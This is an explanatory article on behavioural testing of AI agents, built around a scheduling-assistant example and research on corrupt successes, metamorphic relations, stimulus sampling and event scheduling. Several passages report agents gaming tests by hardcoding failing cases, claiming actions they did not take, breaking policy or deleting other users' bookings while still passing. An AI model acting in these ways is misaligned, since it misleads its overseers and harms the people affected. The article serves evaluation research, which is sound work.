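# Behavioural testing of AI agents across event sequences and varied stimuli

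## What does a behavioural test of an AI agent test?

In a behavioural test of an AI agent, testers put the agent in a controlled situation, send it chosen inputs and events over time, and examine both what it does along the way and whether it finishes its task. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as email, a calendar or a database. The model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next call, over many steps. Developers run these tests before they release an agent and again after they change it. Researchers use them to compare models and to look for behaviour that task completion rates don't measure.

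The scaffold is the code around the model that passes messages to it and carries out its tool calls. The same model can act differently in a different scaffold, so a test result applies only to the combination tested. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes evaluating an agent as evaluating the model and its scaffold working together.

### A meeting with Dana

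For example, a user might ask a scheduling assistant to book a meeting with Dana at 3 pm. Dana then emails to propose 4 pm. The same email arrives again, as can happen when a mail server retries a delivery. Finally, the room-booking tool times out without answering the assistant's request, so the assistant cannot tell whether it has a room.

A stimulus is any input whose content the tester chooses, such as the wording of the user's request or the text of Dana's email. An event is something that happens at a point in time, such as the email arriving, the email arriving again, or the tool failing. A tester can vary an email's content while holding its arrival time fixed, or vice versa. A scenario is one test case, consisting of a starting state (here the calendar, the rooms and everyone's existing bookings), a set of stimuli and events, and a rule for judging the response. A suite is a set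 of scenarios designed together to measure one or more behaviours.

A run is one execution of one scenario by one agent. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same scenario can differ, and testers run each scenario more than once. The trajectory is the full record of a run, with every message, tool call and result in order. The oracle is whatever determines whether the response was correct. It may be a database query, a written rule, or a second language model that reads the trajectory. Other authors use different terms. Anthropic's guide, for example, uses "task" for scenario, "trial" for run, "transcript" for trajectory and "grader" for oracle.

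The guide also separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work in business software, compared grading by the final reply alone with grading that also checked the tool calls and the resulting state. For four agents, the reply-only grade overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points.

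### The same calendar entry, reached two ways

Suppose two assistants both end with the right calendar entry, a 4 pm meeting with Dana in a room. The careful one ignores the duplicate email, and after the timeout it checks whether its booking went through before trying again. The careless one replies to both copies of the email and then deletes a colleague's booking to free a room. An oracle that checks only the user's calendar passes both. If they do this every time, each has a success rate of 100%.

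Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call the careless kind of result a corrupt success. They measured how common it is on τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline under a written policy. They multiplied the benchmark's own score for each run by six further marks, each 0 or 1, so that a single violation cancels the success. Four of the marks cover whether the agent obeyed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, and reported data faithfully. The other two concern the customer's stated wishes and direct questions. In the shop tasks, the success rate fell from 0.79 to 0.58 for GPT-5, from 0.61 to 0.27 for Kimi-K2-Thinking, and from 0.68 to 0.16 for Mistral-Large-3, which dropped from ahead of Kimi to well behind it. Across models and domains, 27 to 78% of the original successes involved at least one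 violation.

Newer models have since replaced all three, and the exact figures should be read with some caution. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents tested. Cao and colleagues checked 150 of its verdicts by hand and confirmed 89%. They then read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94 to 95% for each model. This second check covered only runs the judge had already flagged, so it doesn't measure how often the judge missed violations. The gate also treats every violation as equally disqualifying, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

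*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) examines a run in which a customer asks an airline agent to find and cancel duplicate bookings. The agent cancels the right two and earns a perfect score. AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks trajectories against them, still flagged four phrases as too subjective or too polite and four messages for combining text for the customer with a tool call. It also found that the agent never looked up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. Few customers would care about the phrasing, but the missing check is more serious because a tool call can fail without returning an error. The share of successes that count as corrupt therefore depends heavily on which rules the tester enforces.

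*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), by contrast, reports few policy violations among successful runs on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench: 1 of 152 in one batch and 10 of 189 in another. The oracle there compares the final database with the expected one, so a run that makes a forbidden change usually fails the task as well. Violations were more common in a different set of airline runs, by a Gemma model with no safeguard around it, where 17 of 98 passing runs broke a clause. They were also more common on AgentDojo, a benchmark built to study attacks on tool-using agents, where 71 of 570 successes contained a violation. These results probably differ from Cao and colleagues' figures partly because the two groups count different things. A forbidden cancellation changes the database, but misquoting a refund rule does not. Success rates are least informative about violations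 when the rules cover things that the oracle does not check.

### When a score fails to identify a property

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) generalise this problem in *Position*. They start from equifinality, a term in the behavioural sciences for different paths that lead to the same end. Their first example is two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats.

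Let π stand for an agent's policy, its way of choosing actions given what it has observed so far. Let M(π) be its score on some metric, and φ(π) a property that the tester cares about, such as robustness or decision strategy. If there are two policies with

M(π₁) = M(π₂) but φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂),

then M does not identify φ: someone who knows the score still does not know the property. A behavioural test adds a measure B, computed from the agent's trajectories, for which

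φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂) implies B(π₁) ≠ B(π₂),

even when the scores are equal. For the two scheduling assistants, M is 1 if the right entry is in the calendar, and φ is whether the assistant leaves other people's bookings alone. B could be the number of bookings it deletes that its user does not own, which is zero for the careful assistant and one for the careless one.

Cherep and colleagues give the example of an agent that must fix a bug, where M is 1 if the modified code passes all the provided tests. One agent hardcodes the failing cases, while another works out the wider class of error and repairs the algorithm. Suppose the bug is in a function that converts times to the 24-hour clock and goes wrong in the hour after noon and the hour after midnight, and the tests try "12:00 am" and "12:15 pm". The hardcoding agent adds two lines that return the right answer for exactly those strings, while the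 repairing agent corrects the arithmetic. M is 1 for both. They differ in the property φ, which is whether the fix holds for times that no test tried, because "12:30 am" still fails in the hardcoded version. For B, Cherep and colleagues suggest features of the edits, such as the size of the change, the complexity of the control structure and the level of abstraction. In this example, B could be the number of branches that match a literal test input, which is two for the hardcoding agent and zero for the other.

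Cherep and colleagues concede that in this case the difference is also visible in the finished code. The case is therefore a weak argument for examining trajectories, since a reviewer or a few hidden tests would find the same fault. Their customer-service example is stronger. An agent succeeds if the customer gives a "satisfied" rating. One agent asks questions and works towards a resolution, while another offers a full refund at once. A single conversation might justify either approach. Cherep and colleagues propose to measure how the number of turns varies with the difficulty of the complaint, because an agent whose conduct stays the same as complaints get harder is probably following a script. The tester needs varied stimuli because a single trajectory can't show how the agent's conduct changes with the complaint.

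The implication in this definition runs only one way. B may differ between agents that are alike in φ (two sound bug fixes can differ in size), so a difference in B does not by itself prove a difference in the property. The definition also describes a perfect test without giving a way to confirm that a given test is one. B comes from a finite number of runs in scenarios that somebody chose, so two agents that act alike in all of those scenarios but differently in an untried one receive the same B.

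### Benchmarks, component tests and interpretability

A capability benchmark compares agents by their performance on a fixed set of tasks. A behavioural test can use the same scenarios, as Cao and colleagues did when they reused τ-bench, but the two differ in what the tester computes from the runs. Cherep and colleagues still consider benchmarks effective where the score identifies the property of interest.

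Component tests examine the agent's software piece by piece. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed at BMW and Amazon Web Services. It records each of the agent's operations in a trace, replaces the language model with a mock that returns prepared answers, and uses assertions to compare the trace with the expected one. For the scheduling assistant, the mock would always return a request for a room, and the test would check that the scaffold passes on the right time and reports a timeout properly. Such tests are quick and repeatable, and they help to locate a fault. But because the mock's answers are fixed in advance, these tests can't show what the model does after the timeout, which a behavioural test is meant to find out. Kohl and colleagues fairly object that tests of the whole agent are slow and expensive and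 give little help in finding causes. If the assistant books two rooms, a behavioural test can establish that it does so and under what conditions, but may not show whether the model or the scaffold is at fault.

Interpretability research studies a model's internal representations and the computations that produce its output. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that this cannot fully explain an agent's conduct, which also depends on its memory, its tools and its history of interaction with others. In the view of Cherep and colleagues, a behavioural test finds a pattern and interpretability work then explains how the network produces it. But an agent can reach correct actions through faulty reasoning, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their audit would not detect such reasoning.

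### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

A scheduling assistant may be able to spot a duplicate email when its user asks it to look for one, but seldom do so unprompted. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A scenario that includes the instruction "check for duplicates" mostly measures the capability. A scenario in which Dana's email arrives twice and nobody mentions it also measures the propensity.

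Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that the two need different mathematics. In the standard model of test performance, the chance that a system with ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty b is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and a sets how steep it is. More ability never hurts. With a tendency, too much can be as bad as too little, so they give each item a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

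P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

The resulting curve is hill-shaped. The factor A scales it so that success is certain at the midpoint between the limits, and adjusting the steepness keeps the chance of success near one half at the limits. If u goes to infinity, the last factor becomes 1 and the model reduces to the ordinary capability model. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), but an overcautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500. The scheduling assistant's tendency to ask permission has to fall within a similar band. If the tendency is too weak, the assistant deletes a colleague's booking, and if it is too strong, the assistant writes to its user about every step and never books the room.

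Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the model on six families of language models that they had deliberately pushed towards one extreme or the other. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted better than either did alone, which supports measuring both. However, the datasets they designed consist of easy three-option questions, chosen so that ability would not be the limiting factor. These are very different from a run with tools, interruptions and many steps.

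### From Pavlov to bsuite

The method of controlling inputs and recording outputs is much older than language models. Cherep and colleagues trace it to Thorndike and Pavlov, who looked for laws of learning in animals around the turn of the twentieth century, and to Skinner, who held that psychology should examine only external stimuli and observable behaviour. They take this school partly as a warning that studying only inputs and outputs limits understanding. Their own tests also rely on what can be observed, but the researchers also examine the sequence of actions between input and output and try to infer a strategy from it.

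Ethology, the biological study of behaviour, offers a wider set of questions. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen distinguished four: what causes a behaviour, how it develops in the individual, what function it serves, and how it evolved. *Concept 1*, a page on the study of machine behaviour from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, applies all four to machines. Suppose the scheduling assistant answers Dana twice. The cause might be a scaffold that presents every email as new. The behaviour might have developed through training on conversations in which each message deserved a reply. Its function might be to satisfy users who prefer assistants that answer everything, and its evolution might include an email interface inherited from an older product. A behavioural test mainly helps answer the first question, by establishing the conditions under which the assistant replies twice.

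Animal researchers also learned to question their interpretations of behaviour. The psychologist Lloyd Morgan's rule was to attribute nothing to a higher mental faculty that a lower one could explain. An assistant that leaves the second email unanswered may have recognised a duplicate, or it may ignore every email after the first. A scenario in which the second email proposes 5 pm instead would distinguish these explanations. The primatologist Frans de Waal warned of the opposite error of concluding that an animal lacks an ability because an experiment failed to find it, when the experiment may be at fault.

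*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced bsuite, a set of small experiments for programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. The experiments measure only what an observer can see in the environment. Each had to target one issue, remove confounding factors, challenge the agent, vary smoothly in difficulty and run fast. In a memory experiment, the agent sees a single bit at the first step and must repeat it at the last, and the experimenters vary the number of steps from 1 to 100. An agent with a recurrent network did well up to 30 steps, then dropped sharply to chance. The explanation was that its training had passed error signals back through only 30 steps. An average over all lengths would have hidden the cutoff that pointed to this cause. The suite tested what a learning algorithm could master and had little to do with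 what a finished agent tends to do.

An example from robotics is a closer parallel to the two assistants. Cherep and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Seyde and colleagues restricted a controller to full on or full off. It matched conventional controllers on the usual benchmark score, but such jerky commands can damage a physical robot.

### Are outcomes enough?

Cherep and colleagues argue that how an agent works is often the most reliable guide to what will happen when conditions change. This is a claim about evidence rather than morals, so it matters even to someone who cares only about results. In the room-booking example, if the first request never reached the booking system before the timeout, an assistant that simply retries and one that checks first both end with one room. If the request did go through and only the confirmation was lost, the assistant that retries ends with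 two. Its trajectory shows the missing check even in the first case, where the outcome is fine.

The answer is plausible, but it is an empirical claim that they argue for without testing. A tester could also stage both versions of the timeout and check only the number of rooms booked. Outcome checks across enough different scenarios will catch many failures. Examining trajectories helps most when the dangerous version is rare, too expensive to stage, or one nobody has thought of.

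A defender of outcome-based testing could propose measuring more outcomes. Cherep and colleagues reply that two policies can tie on many scores and still differ in strategy, and that nobody can turn a property into a score before identifying it. Both points are true, but they apply equally to their own measure B. Two agents can tie on any finite list of trajectory measures, and somebody has to think of counting deleted bookings before B can count them. Comparing the sent mail and the whole room database with what they should contain would also expose the careless assistant without using its trajectory. The low violation rates in the τ²-bench airline runs suggest that such comparisons can work well. However, they miss any action that leaves the final state as it should be, such as deleting and then restoring a booking, or opening and reading a private calendar.

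The two camps are closer in practice than they seem from the argument. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do knowledge engineering, reports a "valid task success rate", which counts a run only if it reached the goal and no forbidden change took effect on the way. This rate can be called a richer metric, but it is also a measure computed from trajectories, which is all that Cherep and colleagues require of B.

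The most practical objection comes from Anthropic's guide, which warns that checking for particular tool calls in a particular order is too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. It advises that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". This objection applies to an oracle that prescribes one route, but much less to one that rules out a few acts. For example, "never delete a booking that the user does not own" leaves every other way of finding a room open. The guide's own sample test for a refund agent checks the final state, but also requires an identity check and sets a limit of ten turns. Grading by outcome can also be too rigid. τ²-bench scores agents mainly on the final state of the database, and the guide describes how Claude Opus 4.5 failed one of its flight-booking problems when it found a loophole in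 the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

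## How should the inputs be varied?

The scheduling assistant may book a meeting with Dana correctly once but still fail when the request has a typo, the calendar is fuller, or Dana is the user's manager. Testers therefore write variants of a scenario. They need to know beforehand how each change should affect the agent's behaviour, or they can't tell a fault from a sensible response to a new situation.

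### The three test types of CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which applied ideas from software testing to the language models of the time. Each of those models did a single task, such as deciding whether a tweet was positive or negative. CheckList has three types of test.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers, aimed at one behaviour. In one case for the scheduling assistant, the user asks for a meeting with Dana at 3 pm, the calendar is empty and nothing else happens. The assistant should create one entry at 3 pm. A template such as "Book {person} at {time} on {day}" makes these cases easy to produce, since ten names, eight times and five days give 400 of them.

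An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output. For example, the tester might misspell "meeting" in the user's request and expect the same calendar entry.

A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Ribeiro and colleagues added phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets about airlines and required that the predicted sentiment not become more positive. The tester could rename a colleague's room booking from "catch-up" to "board meeting" and check that the assistant doesn't delete it in a larger share of runs.

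These simple tests exposed many faults in commercial products. Google's sentiment model changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases when the testers swapped one place name for another, and its prediction became more positive in 34.6% of cases when they added an insult. The models are long out of date, but the three types of test apply equally well to agents. Testers can run invariance and directional tests on thousands of real tweets without knowing the correct labels.

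### Metamorphic relations

Invariance and directional tests are both examples of metamorphic relations. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation for a system f as an implication from a relation between inputs to a relation between outputs:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2.

The tester transforms a source input, such as "Book a meeting with Dana at 3 pm", into a follow-up input, such as "Schedule Dana for 15:00". If the inputs stand in a relation Rᵢ, the outputs should stand in a relation Rₒ. In this example, Rᵢ holds if the two requests mean the same thing, and Rₒ holds if the two runs end with the same calendar.

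*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which a single relation covers both inputs and outputs. A follow-up input can then depend on what the system did the first time. For example, the tester lets the assistant book any free room, checks which one it chose, and then asks it to cancel the meeting in that room. The calendar should return to its starting state, whichever room the assistant chose.

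A metamorphic relation can miss faults. An assistant that books 3 am in response to both requests satisfies the relation, so testers still need some cases with known answers. Randomness can also suggest a fault where there is none, because two runs may end differently even if the wording had no effect. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) therefore included an "identity" change, which leaves the text unchanged, among the eight changes applied to 19 science and mathematics problems. Variation under the identity change is noise between runs, so a rewording matters only if it produces more variation than that.

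### Same end state, different words

Since correct runs can take different routes, Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, defines an action metamorphic relation, which compares end states and ignores the text. It is a pair (φ, ψ), where φ transforms the task description and ψ specifies how the two final states should be related. For most changes the requirement is

v(S_f, S₀) = v(S′_f, S₀),

where S₀ is the starting state, S_f and S′_f are the final states after the original and the changed description, and v is a program that returns 1 if the goal has been met and 0 if not. Taken literally, the equation also holds when both runs fail. Gupta avoids this problem by reporting how often v returns 1, so that one check of the calendar can serve every wording of the request.

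ReliabilityBench groups the changes into four categories, which the table applies to the request "Book a meeting with Dana at 3 pm".

| Category | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Synonyms, paraphrase, active or passive voice | "Schedule a meeting with Dana for 3 pm" |
| Structural | Reordered constraints, split or merged instructions | "At 3 pm, with Dana, book a meeting" |
| Contextual | Irrelevant detail, corrections partway through | "Dana is just back from Oslo. Book her for 2, sorry, 3 pm" |
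| Temporal | Date formats, relative times | "Book a meeting with Dana in two hours" |

Gupta tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original task descriptions and 88.1% under "medium" perturbation, which combines synonyms, different date formats, reordering, irrelevant detail, corrections and paraphrase. The success rate of agents built on GPT-4o fell from 95.0% to 88.8%.

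These figures support the general claim that rewording can hurt performance, but not a precise estimate of how much. Each percentage for Gemini comes from 160 runs, and successes fell by 14, from 155 to 141. Each task accounts for eight of those runs, with two agent designs each attempting it twice with injected tool faults and twice without. Two tasks that the agents always failed after rewording would be enough to produce the whole fall. Both models are also several generations old, so these figures may not reflect how sensitive current frontier models are to rewording. And because medium perturbation applies several kinds of change, we can't tell from this result which of them caused the fall.

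### Minimal pairs and edited web pages

A tester can find out which change matters by using a minimal pair, two scenarios that are identical except for one detail. Ribeiro and colleagues asked models whether two questions were duplicates when one said "before" and the other "after", such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and the same question with "before". One model, BERT, wrongly treated such questions as duplicates 98% of the time. To test the assistant, Dana might write "I can only do times before 4" in one scenario and "after 4" in the other. An assistant that ignores the word acts the same way in both and must fail at least one. The tester should count the pair as passed only if both halves are right, because an assistant that always picks a late slot gets one half right by accident.

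Keeping everything else the same is harder in a realistic environment. Cherep and colleagues observe in *Position* that existing test environments are often either realistic but hard to interpret or controlled but too simple, and they propose making controlled edits to realistic ones. To do this, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built ABxLab, described in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, which intercepts web pages and rewrites them before the agent reads them. In their experiments, the agent has two product pages from a test online shop open in separate tabs and has to put the better product in the cart.

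The researchers tested nudges, which influence a choice without removing any option, by inserting a short text such as "This product is a best seller!" below a product's title. They used ten texts and 50 pairs of similar products, with the text on the first product, the second or neither, which makes 1,500 configurations. In the basic experiment the products kept their own prices and ratings. A second experiment used pairs with equal ratings, and a third also edited the pages of those pairs so that the prices matched. Within each experiment, configurations with the same two products differ only in the nudge, so they form true minimal pairs. The effects of price and rating in the basic experiment come from a statistical comparison across different products, whose other qualities could contribute. For price, those qualities probably contributed little, since the preference for the cheaper product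 largely disappeared once the displayed prices matched.

The table shows how many percentage points each factor added to the chance of choosing a product, for people and for four of the 17 models.

| | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged | Nudged, with price and rating matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
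| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

For 14 of the 17 models, a higher rating added roughly 30 to 80 points. Thirty people made the same choices, 50 each. They responded much less, and only the nudges had a statistically significant effect on them. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more easily swayed than people on every dimension they measured. The evidence for this is strong for ratings but mixed for nudges. In the basic experiment, the only one that included people, nudges had a smaller effect on nine of the 17 models than on people, for whom the effect was 9.9 points. The largest effects on agents come from the matched conditions, which have no human comparison.

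Sensitivity to a cue is not always a fault. If two products have the same price and rating and the user has stated no preference, an expert recommendation is a reasonable way to decide between them, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a real saving. GPT-4.1 Nano's tendency to choose whichever product appears first is much harder to defend. When Cherep and colleagues added a user description stating that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of such recommendations nearly vanished. Before calling an agent biased, a tester should therefore state what the user wants and check whether the agent departs from it.

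### Factorial and pairwise designs

When two products had equal ratings, a nudge raised GPT-5's chance of choosing one by 21.7 percentage points. When the researchers also made the prices equal in the same pairs of products, the nudge raised it by 53.3 points. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor (the nudge) depends on the level of another (the price difference). Testers can't detect interactions if they only change one factor at a time from a single baseline.

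A full factorial design includes every combination of levels. Suppose a tester varies five factors for the scheduling assistant, each with three levels: the style of the request, the way it gives the time, Dana's relationship to the user, the state of the 4 pm slot and the response of the room-booking tool. The full design has 3⁵ = 243 cases, or 1,215 runs at five runs per case. A sixth three-level factor would triple both numbers. The order of events could also be a factor, but it needs separate treatment.

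A pairwise design includes every combination of levels for every two factors, but not every combination of all the factors. The US standards agency NIST gives a small example with four on/off settings, where five cases cover every pair of values and the full design has 16. With five factors of three levels there are 10 pairs of factors and 9 combinations for each, so 90 pairs of values to cover. One case covers 10 of them, so nine cases would suffice if no pair ever appeared twice. That turns out to be impossible. The smallest design has eleven cases, according to Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues (2019), in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*. One such design is:

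| Case | Request | Time given as | Dana is a | 4 pm slot | Room tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plain | 3 pm | colleague | free | works |
| 2 | plain | 15:00 | client | busy | times out |
| 3 | plain | in two hours | manager | tentative | no rooms |
| 4 | terse | 3 pm | manager | busy | no rooms |
| 5 | chatty | 3 pm | client | tentative | times out |
| 6 | chatty | 15:00 | colleague | tentative | no rooms |
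| 7 | terse | in two hours | colleague | busy | times out |
| 8 | chatty | in two hours | manager | free | times out |
| 9 | terse | 15:00 | client | free | no rooms |
| 10 | terse | in two hours | client | tentative | works |
| 11 | chatty | 15:00 | manager | busy | works |

For any two columns, all nine combinations of their values appear in at least one case. But any three factors have 27 combinations, and eleven cases can include at most eleven of them. An assistant that deletes a colleague's booking only when Dana is a client, the slot is busy and there are no rooms would pass the whole suite, because no case has all three conditions.

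How much this matters depends on how many factors it takes to trigger a typical fault. In research on conventional software, tests of every pair would have caught about 70% of faults, tests of every three-way combination about 90%, and tests of every six-way combination all the faults in the systems examined. It isn't clear that these figures carry over to agents. An agent can also pass a case by luck, so the tester may miss a fault even in a pair that the design covers, unless they run it several times. *STELLAR* (2026) describes a method of searching for inputs that make language-model applications fail. It uses too many features to test every combination. One of the methods it uses for comparison covers combinations of four features.

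Pairwise designs are good for finding failures but poor for identifying their causes. If case 4 fails, the cause could be the terse request, Dana's seniority, the busy slot, the lack of rooms or some combination. The tester can build minimal pairs around case 4, changing one value at a time until the failure disappears. If the tester wants to estimate the size of each effect, a full factorial design over two or three important factors is usually a better use of the same runs.

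### When a change alters the task

All of these designs depend on the tester knowing what each change does to the task, which is easy to get wrong. "In two hours" means 3 pm only if the clock in the test environment reads 1 pm. "Book a room, then email Dana" and "Email Dana, then book a room" contain the same instructions, but a user may want Dana to hear nothing until the room is booked. Zheng and colleagues illustrate metamorphic testing with a sentiment classifier that should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label. This is correct when the only labels are positive, neutral and negative, but a system that awards stars should rate the second sentence higher.

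Mistakes of this kind produce many false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 with 36 metamorphic relations, and on average the models violated a relation 18% of the time. The researchers examined 937 of the violations by hand and found that only around 60% were real faults. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), a later paper on their testing tool, reports false alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. A tester who reports every violation as a failure could therefore greatly overstate how fragile a model is.

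Testers can check a change in several ways before relying on it. LLMORPH lets the tester attach conditions to a relation and marks a test as invalid if they don't hold. De Zarzà and colleagues validated their rewordings manually. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model with access to the agent's database and policy to check each generated test. If a test mentions a reservation code, the reservation must exist and match the details in the test. The test's success criteria must also agree with the policy. For the scheduling assistant, a tester could show each reworded request to someone who hasn't seen the original and ask them what should end up in the calendar. Gupta describes no such check for ReliabilityBench, so in some of the 14 lost runs the agent may have responded reasonably to a request whose meaning had changed.

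Testers also need changes that alter the meaning of the input. An assistant that always books 3 pm would pass every invariance test built on a 3 pm meeting, and only a request for a different time would expose it. De Zarzà and colleagues included a less clear-cut change, adding contrasts with other scenarios or common misconceptions to a problem. This lowered scores more than any other change, by up to 0.45 on a scale based on similarity to the correct solution. They interpret the drop as a weakness in how models handle distraction, but acknowledge that the change does not strictly preserve meaning. Part of the drop may therefore have occurred because the problem itself changed, rather than because the models were distracted.

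### Many wordings of one scenario

Suppose a tester writes 100 versions of Dana's duplicated email, all with the same meaning, and the assistant handles 95 of them correctly. The 95% measures how well the assistant handles one kind of duplicate, from one person, in one calendar. It is weak evidence of how the assistant would handle a duplicate invoice, a calendar invitation that arrives twice, or the same message forwarded by two colleagues.

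Psychologists call this the problem of stimulus sampling. If an experimenter wants to know whether people trust women more than men, and shows every participant the same photographs of one woman and one man, the result may depend on those two faces. Recruiting more participants doesn't help, because the experiment still contains only one woman and one man. Herbert Clark made this argument in 1973 about the words used in language experiments, and Gary Wells and Paul Windschitl extended it to social psychology in 1999. Their remedy is to treat the stimuli as a sample too, and to use several examples of each category the conclusion covers.

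The shopping experiments show how much the choice of example can matter. Two of ABxLab's ten nudges appeal to authority. One describes the product as highly recommended by leading experts, and the other as the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. The Wirecutter nudge had the largest effect of the ten in every experiment, and it also seems to account for most of the effect on people. A study that used only the Wirecutter nudge would have made agents look more deferential to authority than one that used only the expert nudge. Cherep and colleagues warn that nudges of the same theoretical type are not interchangeable.

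Ribeiro and colleagues' trial of CheckList supports the same conclusion. Eighteen people each spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs worth fixing, while those given a list of abilities to test found 5.5. A third group had both the list and templates, which raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198, but found only slightly more bugs (6.2). Most of the gain came from testing more kinds of behaviour, although the numbers are rough because each group had only six people. Ribeiro and colleagues also report that some testers missed bugs because their cases were too alike.

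Rewordings are the right way to measure sensitivity to wording. But a tester with 200 runs who wants to know how the assistant handles duplicates in general will usually learn more from 100 scenarios with two wordings each than from two scenarios with 100 wordings each. The best balance depends on how much results vary between scenarios and between runs. The scenarios must differ in ways that could affect the response, such as who sends the duplicate, how long after the original it arrives, and what harm acting on both would do. Changing only Dana's name in a template does not create a new scenario for this purpose.

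## How is a sequence of events built and delivered?

Dana's email proposing 4 pm might reach the assistant before it has done anything, while it is choosing a room, or an hour after it has told its user that the meeting is booked. The right response differs in each case, even though the email's text is the same. A tester therefore has to control the timing and order of events as well as their content.

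### Environments that wait for the agent

In many test environments, the world changes only when the agent acts. In τ-bench, the database stays the same between the agent's tool calls. In VendingBench, where an agent runs a vending-machine business, time moves forward only when the agent acts, and all new events arrive in one batch each simulated morning. Tests in synchronous environments like these are easy to repeat because a model's speed doesn't affect which events it meets. But they can't test what happens if a colleague takes the last room between the agent's search and its booking.

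In an asynchronous environment, the world changes on its own. *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark of agents in multiplayer shooter games, runs the game and each agent on separate threads. The game advances at fixed intervals while the agents reason, and each agent takes the latest observation when it is ready to decide. This is close to real use, but a busy server or slow network can change the result of a run. A simulated clock avoids much of this. The test software measures how long the model took to respond, moves the clock forward by that amount, and delivers any events due in that time.

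### Agents Research Environments

Meta Superintelligence Labs (2025), in *ARE*, introduced Agents Research Environments, a platform for building asynchronous tests with a simulated clock. Its environments consist of apps, such as email and a calendar, that keep their own data and offer tools to the agent. Anything that happens in them is an event, and each event passes through four stages:

1. Creation. A tool call by the agent or the user creates an event, or the scenario's schedule does.
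2. Scheduling. The event enters a queue ordered by time.
3. Execution. A loop takes events from the queue, carries them out, and captures the results, changes of state and errors.
4. Logging. The platform stores each event with its time and details, so that a tester can replay the run.

A dependency graph controls when events happen. An arrow from one event to another means the second can't happen until the first has completed successfully. Arrows never form a loop, and an event with several incoming arrows waits for all the events they come from. An event's trigger may be absolute (a fixed time) or relative (a delay after another event). The platform also has conditional events, which repeatedly check whether something is true and complete when it is, and validation events, which end the run as a failure if the agent hasn't reached a milestone by a deadline.

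The scheduling assistant's scenario could have this graph:

| Event | Waits for | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A. The user asks for a meeting with Dana at 3 pm | nothing | start of the run |
| B. The assistant invites Dana for 3 pm | A | the assistant's own action |
| C. Dana's email proposes 4 pm | B | 2 minutes after B |
| D. The same email arrives again | C | 30 seconds after C |
| E. The room-booking tool times out | C | the assistant's first room request after C |
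| F. A check of the calendar and the room bookings | D and E | 10 minutes after the later of the two |

No arrow connects D and E, so either can come first, depending on how soon the assistant asks for a room. A tester who wants the duplicate to always come before the timeout can make E wait for D.

The relative trigger for C delivers the email at the same point in the task, however fast the assistant works. With an absolute trigger, such as two minutes into the run, a fast assistant may have already invited Dana while a slow one is still reading the calendar. However, under the relative trigger, an assistant that books a room without inviting Dana never receives the email, so its run doesn't test for duplicates. Testers should count such runs separately, since they are neither passes nor failures.

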